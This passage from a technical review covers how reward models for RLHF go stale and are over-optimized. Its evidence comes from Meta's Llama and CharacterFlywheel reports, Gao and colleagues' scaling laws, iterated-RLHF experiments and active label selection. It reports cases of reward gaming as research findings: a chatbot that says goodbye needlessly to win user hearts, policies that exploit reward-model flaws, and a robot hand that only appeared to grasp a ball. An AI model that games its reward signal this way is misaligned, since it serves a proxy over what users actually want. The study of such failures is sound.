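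"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports how other organizations' reward models performed on Meta's helpfulness comparisons. Open Assistant's reward model agreed with Meta's labelers only 53.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, asked to pick the better response, agreed 58.6% of the time, and Meta's own helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time. Open Assistant's model may have scored lower than Meta's partly because the responses differed from those it was trained on, but it was also built on a different network and trained on judgments made under different instructions.

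### Labels on nearly equal responses

The reward models' accuracy depended heavily on how different the two responses were. The table shows how often each model agreed with labelers on the kind of comparison it was built to judge.

| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
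| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell, even though Meta asked for harder prompts as the project went on. Touvron and colleagues explained that labelers increasingly had to choose between two good responses.

A label on a near-tie gives a reward model much less information than a label on a clear preference. If people prefer one kind of response 94% of the time, a majority of three people will favor it about 99% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 comparisons for the majority to favor it 95% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages in the table also include the reward models' own mistakes, but it explains why each new label tends to be less informative as the policy improves.

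Even so, the reward models were still getting more accurate when Meta stopped collecting labels, and Touvron and colleagues concluded that more labels would help further. Each additional label may still have improved accuracy less than earlier ones did, because the researchers measured accuracy by weekly batch and the later batches were much larger. Meta had about 280,000 comparisons after seven weeks and five times as many after 14. The later batches also covered more recent responses, so the trend doesn't separate the benefit of more labels from that of newer ones.

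### Five versions of the chatbot

As new human labels arrived, Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At first it used only best-of-N sampling, which selected the best responses from the largest model, and trained the next version to imitate them. After V4, Meta added PPO.

V3 of Llama 2's chat model was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. It had been trained only on responses from V2, so it could easily lose any skill that V2's top-scoring responses rarely showed. Meta then trained later versions on the best responses from all earlier ones. This fix used stored responses instead of new human comparisons. Touvron and colleagues reported that it solved the problem, though they gave no figures.

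The researchers also checked the reward models' scores against human judgment. Three people rated each response in a test set on a seven-point scale, and higher-rated responses generally had higher scores for both helpfulness and safety. As a further precaution, they compared the scores with those of a more general reward model trained on published comparisons. They saw no sign that Meta's scores were drifting away from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates to the reward models might be the reason. They did not test this hypothesis, which would have required training another policy for just as long against a reward model that never changed.

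Other results suggest that the reward models' scores may have been somewhat too favorable. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 chose the latest version more than 60% of the time. In a separate test, people chose the largest Llama 2-Chat model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The tests used different prompts, so the gap between their results isn't a clean measurement.

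### Six more rounds for Llama 3

Meta repeated the process for its next models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it ran six rounds of training and collected new human comparisons for each. The report breaks the comparisons down by subject (82% were general English and 7% were coding) but doesn't give the total number.

Meta now trained only on comparisons in which the labeler had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded the rest, though it had paid for those labels too. As the model improved, labelers wrote more complex prompts that targeted its weak areas. They could also edit the response they chose to improve it. The edited version ranked above both originals, so Meta could get a clear difference even when the two originals were similar.

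The reward model's role also shrank. It still picked the best of 10 to 30 responses for the policy to imitate, but for the last step Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, by making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

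Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but mainly used the latest batches for DPO because they more closely resembled what the current policy would write. A reward model can score new responses that nobody has compared, whereas DPO learns only from the pairs in its data. Removing the reward model from the last step therefore probably increased the need for recent comparisons, though the report doesn't include a test of DPO with older ones.

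### Testing old reward models on new labels

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained labelers compared responses by how engaging they were, and the team retrained its reward model on all the labels collected so far each time a new batch came in. The team then tested four successive reward models on four batches from late 2024, a kind of measurement missing from the Llama 2 paper.

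| Latest labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These figures are for finished conversations that labelers read. Every reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training, and accuracy recovered once the team added labels from those batches. When labelers chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%, about the same as guessing.

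This supports Meta's claim that reward models go out of date, but changes in the chatbot may not be the main cause. The September model's accuracy dropped at once to 57% on the October batch and was still at that level in December. If changes in the chatbot were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the chatbot moved further from the version the reward model was trained on. The batches may have differed in other ways, such as in their conversations or labelers. Nie and colleagues said they had kept the labeling instructions largely consistent, but they didn't say whether they had kept the test comparisons out of training. If they hadn't, memorization could explain part of the high accuracy on batches used in training.

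Noisy labels made reward models harder to assess. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair of responses. Training on these judgments raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points on test pairs where all three agreed, but by at most 2.4 points when the test used one randomly chosen person's judgment. A developer who tests only on single judgments could therefore underestimate how much new labels helped.

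### Gains in live tests

Before the public launch in July 2024, people preferred each new version to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. These small improvements added up, and the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for the second version to 46.2% for the seventh.

After the launch, Meta tested eight further versions, each time randomly assigning users to either the new version or the current one for a week. It measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users engaged with them (depth). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues wrote that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their table shows that seven improved each measure and only six improved both. Some of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

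The improvement can't all be attributed to new human labels, because Meta changed other things too. The ninth version increased engagement breadth by 1.7%, about the same gain that Nie and colleagues attributed to its new image-generation feature. A change of training algorithm added 1.5% in a separate test. Engagement also measures use, and people may use a chatbot more without getting better answers.

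Repeated labeling did not prevent over-optimization. According to the reward model, version 12 wrote the better response to 70.7% of users' prompts but only 43.7% of internal ones. Depth fell by 2.9% when real users tried it. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the policy too hard against the reward model and decided to keep the predicted win rate below 65%. They wrote that later versions did so, but their table gives 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. The limit is therefore a poor guide to when over-optimization begins, and Meta still needed live tests with people to detect the harm.

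In a controlled test, Meta trained two policies from the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta did not vary the comparisons, so the test did not measure the value of new human labels. But it suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit of up-to-date data without asking labelers for more comparisons.

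### Reactions from users

Human feedback can also come from a chatbot's ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, would react to a response with a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses got one, so the team raised the share to 10% in the million responses used for training to give the model enough examples to learn from.

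The reward model's scores were a good indication of how users would react to different versions of the chatbot. For each of ten versions, the team averaged the scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts when users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

This result looks much better than the accuracy of Nie and colleagues' reward models on later batches, but the task was easier. Averaging over thousands of responses cancels out many errors that matter when a reward model has to choose between two responses. Meta also hadn't trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model. All ten were past versions, so the test doesn't show how long the reward model would stay accurate.

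Han and colleagues then trained policies using the heart score together with reward models for helpfulness and safety. When they gave the heart score a small weight, the policy received 9.7% more hearts from users than one trained without it. With three times that weight, the increase was 28%, but the helpfulness score dropped by 16%, compared with 4% for the smaller weight. The policy trained with the larger weight also began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get one.

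One dataset of user reactions was enough for a measurable gain, as long as the team didn't optimize the policy too far. Han and colleagues limited the damage by adjusting the weights, without collecting new reactions. Nie and colleagues found similar problems with signals such as thumbs-up, and used those signals only to help choose responses for imitation. They relied on comparisons from trained labelers for reinforcement learning because they could better control the quality of those labels.

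### Other reasons for repeated rounds

These reports describe what Meta did and how its models changed over time, but Meta might have done nearly as well with fewer rounds. They are therefore weaker evidence that new labels were necessary than Anthropic's controlled experiment, which used equal numbers of comparisons.

Developers also have practical reasons to collect labels in batches. Lambert describes a typical labeling contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and gives an example costing about $500,000. Developers use the early deliveries to correct the instructions, and often throw out much of that data because it is poor. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, they may still have to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from models they don't trust. Weekly labeling can therefore continue because of a contract, whether or not the reward model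 needs it.

It has also become harder to find out how developers collect human feedback. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the published documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found little detail about this in the recent ones. Some developers use no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, describes training a language model against an existing public reward model.

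## Experiments with simulated labelers, 2022 to 2026

Measuring how long a batch of comparisons stays useful takes many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made such measurements practical by replacing the human labelers with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose scores are treated within the experiment as the true quality of an output.

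The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labeled the response with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one of these models, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling. The gold model also scored the policy's responses, but its scores did not affect the optimization.

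In these experiments, the trained reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, as people's ratings had in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

gold score gained = d (a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

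gold score gained = d (a − b log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. In both formulas, a larger a means a faster climb, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper fall.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.1 in the best-of-N formula. The gain is then d − 0.1d², which peaks at d = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero. At that point the KL divergence, d², is 25 nats and the gold score is 2.5. At d = 10, or 100 nats, the gain is back to zero. These constants are only for illustration, because best-of-N sampling would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach 25 nats. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples, which is about 10 nats.

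For reinforcement learning, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The slope is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 log d, which reaches zero when log d is 1, so the peak is at d = e, or about 2.7. The KL divergence there is about 7.4 nats, and the gold score is about 1.36. The gain disappears by about 55 nats. The peak's position depends heavily on b. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises the gold score there to 1.79.

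Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fit the data, rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they settled on using data up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples.

A developer needs some human judgments to use the formulas to decide when to stop, since estimating a and b requires knowing the true quality of outputs at several distances. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the trained reward model's own score, which is the one a developer has.

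They linked the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. Picking high-scoring outputs then selects for luck as well as quality, so true quality rises only about half as fast as the score. Noise of this kind mostly lowers a. Gao and colleagues attributed the gold score's eventual fall to distribution shift, which they expected to account for most of b. Their example, a reward model that overrates very long answers, fails in the same way as the one in the houseplant example.

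### Larger reward models, more labels and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave better results with 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while b fell smoothly. A developer could therefore optimize the policy further against a larger reward model, using the same labels, before quality declined. Anthropic's split-data test had already suggested that a developer can gain some reliability by using more computing instead of more labeling.

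More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on the test comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

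The same labels supported about as much optimization when the policy was larger. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the pattern may not extend to much larger models.

The KL penalty is popular, but it didn't raise a policy's gold score at a given KL divergence. It raised only the score from the trained reward model. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which stopping the training early would also have done. On this evidence, the penalty doesn't extend the range in which old labels are useful. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result could depend on their training settings.

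"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so distances in nats are not comparable between the two methods. When the methods were compared at equal scores from the trained reward model, the curves of the simulated labeler's scores looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

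Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train policies with between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit summarization data. They tried seven strengths of the constraint on KL divergence and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point, and the reinforcement learning formula fit them well. When the constraint was loose, policies typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Rafailov and colleagues argued that this happens because any set of comparisons covers only a tiny part of the possible outputs. For example, if one label favors A over B and another favors B over A, DPO's loss is just as low for a policy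 that always writes C, which nobody has compared, as for one that writes A and B equally often.

### Where a gold model differs from people

A gold model gives the same pair the same label every time, whereas the InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Gao and colleagues tried adding randomness to the labels but went back to consistent ones because the randomness made their results noisier. Projects that use human labelers therefore probably need more labels than theirs did to reach the same quality.

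Later experiments have added random errors, but human labelers also make systematic errors. Labelers in 2019 rewarded copied sentences, and Anthropic's labelers often preferred answers with broken web addresses. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Nothing similar can happen in their setup, because an output with a high gold score is good by definition. The experiments therefore measure only the over-optimization that comes from the gap between a reward model and its labels, and leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

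The gold model's errors may also resemble those of the reward models trained on its labels, since all of them were built on GPT-3. If both overrate long answers, the gold score can keep rising after people would have started to object, so over-optimization may begin earlier with human judges than in these curves. Gao and colleagues gave this correlation as one reason their results might not carry over to real projects.

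In one example of the problem, a policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model selected from its answers. From 10 answers, the reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in the road, which had a gold score of 0.55 and was therefore the better answer by the experiment's standard.

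The gold model also had to score outputs unlike its training data. OpenAI had trained it mostly on rankings of imitation models' responses, so, like any other reward model, it may be unreliable on heavily optimized text. Comparisons between conditions, such as 2,000 labels against 8,000, are therefore more trustworthy than the exact distance at which a curve turns down.

### How far a batch of labels can take a policy

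Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. When K is below log M, the policy could still improve by moving further. When K is above log M, the labels contain too little information to guide the extra movement, and the policy risks over-optimization. The formula therefore implies that the distance a developer lets the policy move should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

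The exact upper limit, which Aouad and colleagues proved for a simplified model, is

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores among possible responses, and p is the share of those responses that would suit a given prompt. The part with K is the same limit that Mroueh had derived for any policy. The part with M comes from counting responses: M comparisons involve at most 2M of them, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of n draws averages at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with n.

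The table gives the limits for σ = 1 and p = 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Comparisons | Useful distance (nats) | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in labels lets the policy move about 2.3 nats further, and the last increase raises the limit on the gain by only 14%. These distances assume an ideal policy that moves only to make better responses more likely. PPO moves much further for the same gain, so a real run with 100,000 comparisons wouldn't necessarily have to stop at 7.6 nats. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, as in offline collection. Aouad and colleagues left to future work the case where earlier labels influence later ones.

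A test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, selected the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The gold model came from the Llama family and the reward models from the Qwen family, so shared errors are somewhat less of a worry than in the 2022 experiments.

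For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve fit the larger reward models nearly as well, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. It explained about 95% to 96% when the researchers added random errors that reversed a third of the labels.

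The experiments provide strong evidence of slow growth but weaker evidence for this particular curve. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fit as well as its square root, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from a wider variety of requests, which a developer could arrange without buying more labels. The curves were fitted to how high the gold score rose, not to how far the policy had moved when the score peaked, so they support the advice about distance only indirectly. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, and nobody has yet tested the formula on a policy trained by reinforcement learning or on human preferences.

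If the formula is roughly right, collecting a bigger first batch of labels is a poor way to prepare for a long training run. A developer who wants to move the policy much further has to use a better reward model or collect labels differently.

### Four rounds of new labels

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what new rounds of labels would add. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, and before each step the developer labels the latest outputs and trains a new reward model. Each step covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so the k steps together gain

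d (a − b log d + b log k)

The last term, b d log k, is the benefit of working in rounds. In the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = e, one round gives a gold score of 1.36. A second round raises it by 0.94, a third by 0.55 and a fourth by 0.39. The term contains b but not a, so under these assumptions new rounds reduce the harm from distribution shift but not from noise.

The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, which would normally require as many new labels in each round as the first did, so four rounds would use four times the labels. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the steps became too short, and they ran no experiment with repeated rounds.

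In 2025, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of simulated labeling and training for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million. The researchers repeated nearly every condition eight times with different random seeds, far more than would have been feasible with human labelers.

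They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Decision | Options compared |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | The latest 1,000, an equal share from every round (1,000 in total), or all labels so far |
| Reward used in training | The latest reward model, the average or the lowest score of all of them, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | The original imitation model, the latest policy, or a blend of earlier policies |

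Pooling all the labels worked best, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the average gold score of first-round policies collapsed to below zero, while fourth-round policies that started from the imitation model still scored above zero, whichever labels the reward model was trained on.

A fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons held up much better at long distances than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data. Which outputs the gold model had labeled must therefore have mattered, as in Anthropic's experiment with equal numbers of human comparisons. However, producing the fourth-round outputs had taken 3,000 earlier labels. Wolf and colleagues reported no run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer who can collect 4,000 labels should spread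 them over four rounds.

The first round was also a weak baseline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. This experiment used different models and data, but a developer who starts with 50,000 comparisons would probably see a later collapse and a smaller benefit from the second round.

Improvements shrank after about three rounds for most methods. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts smaller gains from each new round, but the experiment was not a real test of that prediction, because the best-performing policies started each round from the imitation model instead of continuing from the previous round.

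New labels fixed the reward model more easily than they fixed the policy. When training continued from the latest policy, an over-optimized policy usually stayed bad, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its responses had become so uniform that training had little variety to learn from. Blending in earlier policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. These results support Anthropic's earlier practice of retraining its policies from scratch every week.

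Some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every method. The average scores from the gold model and the trained reward model drew closer with each round, but the spread of their scores still differed at high KL divergence. Combining reward models with 70 million parameters gave no clear advantage over using the latest one, but with 160 million parameters, some combinations came close to the results of pooling the labels.

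### Choosing which outputs to label

Developers can also save labels by choosing more informative pairs, which Christiano and colleagues had tried in 2017 with mixed results. A much larger attempt has reported the biggest savings so far. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. Their simulated labeler was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices were deliberately inconsistent, as it picked each response with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. They compared four procedures:

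- Offline collection used only responses from the starting policy.
- Batched collection retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons.
- Continuous collection updated both models after every 64 comparisons.
- The fourth procedure was continuous collection with a method for choosing informative pairs.

In the fourth procedure, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model had 100 small networks attached, each making its own prediction, and the labeler received the pair of responses on which the predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

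This procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline collection with 200,000. Performance here means how often the simulated labeler would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing pairs reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

The tenfold saving comes from several improvements together. The continuous procedures trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline procedure used random pairs. The researchers also developed each procedure by trial and error. They plotted the four results separately, and both continuous collection and the choice of pairs helped considerably.

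They also projected that their method with 1 million labels would match offline collection with 1 billion. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, this thousandfold saving is a guess that depends on extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they had. The projected ratio is so large partly because the offline curve is nearly flat by then, so a small difference in quality corresponds to an enormous number of labels.

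Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline collection but clearly worse than their continuous method with a reward model. The reward model therefore still reduced the number of labels needed, even when new ones arrived continually. In earlier methods of continuous training, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches, although every batch contained new comparisons. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, without changing the labels.

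Choosing which pairs to label doesn't always work better than picking them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DPO on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, sampling responses from the current policy and having AI judges label them. With the same number of labels per step, a method for choosing pairs barely improved win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggested that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

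The two methods use different selection criteria, which may explain much of the disagreement. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs whose outcome was uncertain. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts to which the policy's responses were least predictable, then pairs whose implied scores were furthest apart. A large gap can mean that the model already predicts the answer confidently, so the label adds little. Oh and colleagues tested only this method, so their result is weak evidence against choosing pairs in general.

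Their experiments also showed that a policy can get worse even when its labels are new. With a weak judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons by that judge's own standard while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10%, although the labels always came from the current policy's responses. Choosing which pairs to label prevented some of these failures in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model. With random pairs, its average accuracy dropped by about 10 to 12 points under two of the judges because a few runs collapsed. It hardly changed when the method chose the pairs.

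*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the same idea to building datasets. It retrains a reward model as labels arrive and uses the model's uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to label next. Because the responses come from a pool of other language models, the system can reduce the number of labels without keeping the labeled responses close to what a particular policy writes.

Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. A method that makes each cycle 20 times slower is hard to justify when another model supplies labels cheaply. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for choosing comparisons carefully in fields such as medicine, where each one may need an expert's time.

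## Later rounds without human labelers

Anthropic and Meta both needed judgments of their current policy's outputs, and both got them from people, Anthropic in weekly rounds and Meta in 14 batches. A developer might be able to get such judgments without people. The simulated experiments got them from a gold reward model, but that model's judgments are correct by definition, so the experiments can't show whether a real substitute would work.

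Developers have four main alternatives to collecting a new batch of human comparisons. They can get more out of the old comparisons, have a language model compare the new outputs, ask people to judge only the hardest cases, or replace comparisons with automatic checks and written criteria.

### Reweighting old comparisons

The cheapest option is to keep the old labels and change how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refitted the reward model partway through training so that comparisons resembling the current policy's outputs counted most. In its basic form, their method gives each comparison of outputs A and B the weight

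w = π(A|x) π(B|x) / (ρ(A|x) ρ(B|x))

where π is the current policy and ρ is the starting policy that wrote both outputs. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times as much as before. Statisticians call this importance weighting. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss the reward model would have on comparisons of the current policy's own outputs.

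Suppose 10 of the 1,000 comparisons in the houseplant example had included a twelve-tip answer, and people had rejected it every time. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per tip would still add a point for each one, because the other 990 comparisons favor longer lists. Once the policy starts writing long lists, reweighting makes those 10 comparisons count most, and the refitted model stops rewarding extra tips. In the original example, though, nobody had compared a long list, so reweighting cannot supply the missing judgment.

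Ackermann and colleagues also argued that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training. They assumed that the reward model is too simple to reproduce people's preferences exactly, so it makes errors on some outputs. Fitting it to the starting policy's outputs puts those errors on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind leads to the same fit, but finding the best policy requires a reward model that is accurate on the outputs the trained policy produces.

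In practice, it matters which outputs people compare, because no developer has unlimited labels or a reward model that can represent people's preferences perfectly. With both, the choice of outputs would not matter, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and an unlimited sample would eventually cover everything.

In practice, the weights become extreme. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 190 million. A few comparisons would then outweigh all the others. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, so even this pair counts at most about 2% more than it would without weighting. They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also began measuring the KL penalty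 from the current policy instead of the starting one, because the reward model should now be accurate near the current policy.

The method worked well in tests on Reddit summaries, where a gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. A policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO (averages of three runs). With 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate was 79.8%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary PPO. The gains on short chatbot replies were only about 3 to 4 percentage points.

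Most of the improvement may have come from moving the KL penalty's reference point. In a single set of runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with a moved reference point and the same reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The weights barely differed from one another, which fits this explanation. Refitting the reward model more often gave worse results, contrary to the argument about distribution shift. Ackermann and colleagues suspected a side effect of restarting part of the training algorithm at each refit. The best evidence for reweighting itself comes from a two-dimensional toy problem, where they used the full weights and the policy came close to optimal after three stages.

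### Adapting a reward model with unlabeled outputs

MetaRM also relies on old comparisons but uses the policy's new outputs as a guide to which comparisons matter. Dou, Liu and colleagues noticed in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* that after PPO training, a reward model gave nearly the same score to different responses to the same prompt. They wanted it to distinguish between the new responses again without new human labels.

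In each training step, the program takes five unlabeled responses to each of several prompts and temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for responses to the same prompt. It then measures the adjusted model's errors on a batch of old human comparisons, works out which changes would reduce those errors, and applies them to the original model. To a first approximation, an old comparison has more influence if learning from it also spreads out the scores of the new responses.

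The new responses don't show which one people would prefer. If a reward model overrates answers with twelve tips, widening the gap between its scores could make the error worse. The responses may also deserve similar scores, since labelers for Anthropic and Meta found it harder to choose between responses as the policies improved.

Dou and colleagues alternated this procedure with PPO over several rounds, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. After each round, people compared the model's responses to 100 prompts with those of the imitation model it had started from. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's responses. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties.

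| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 69% |

The policies improved for three or four rounds without new labels, then got slightly worse. The test used only 100 prompts, so a 4-point drop could be chance, but GPT-4's ratings also fell after the same rounds. Dou and colleagues concluded that the method has an upper limit that depends on the task. People also preferred the best MetaRM policy to one trained with ordinary PPO, by 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. This comparison somewhat favored MetaRM because its best round was chosen afterward, and the tests did not include a policy trained with new human comparisons.

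Other methods generate labels for the new outputs from what the system has already learned. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), for example, needed outside preferences only for the initial dataset. Such labels can't correct an error that the system lacks the information to detect. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method of this kind, it won 57.1% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, a lower share than ordinary PPO, though its results varied widely between runs.

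### AI labels on new outputs

A separate language model can bring in outside information, because it has learned from text and feedback that the reward model was not trained on. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced the best-known version in 2022. Researchers gave a language model a written principle and two responses, had it choose the response that fit the principle better, and trained a reward model on its choices. The general approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An AI labeler can judge each new batch within hours, so a developer can repeat the labeling whenever the policy changes. Ding and colleagues objected that this works only if the labeler's judgments already match the preferences the developer wants to teach.

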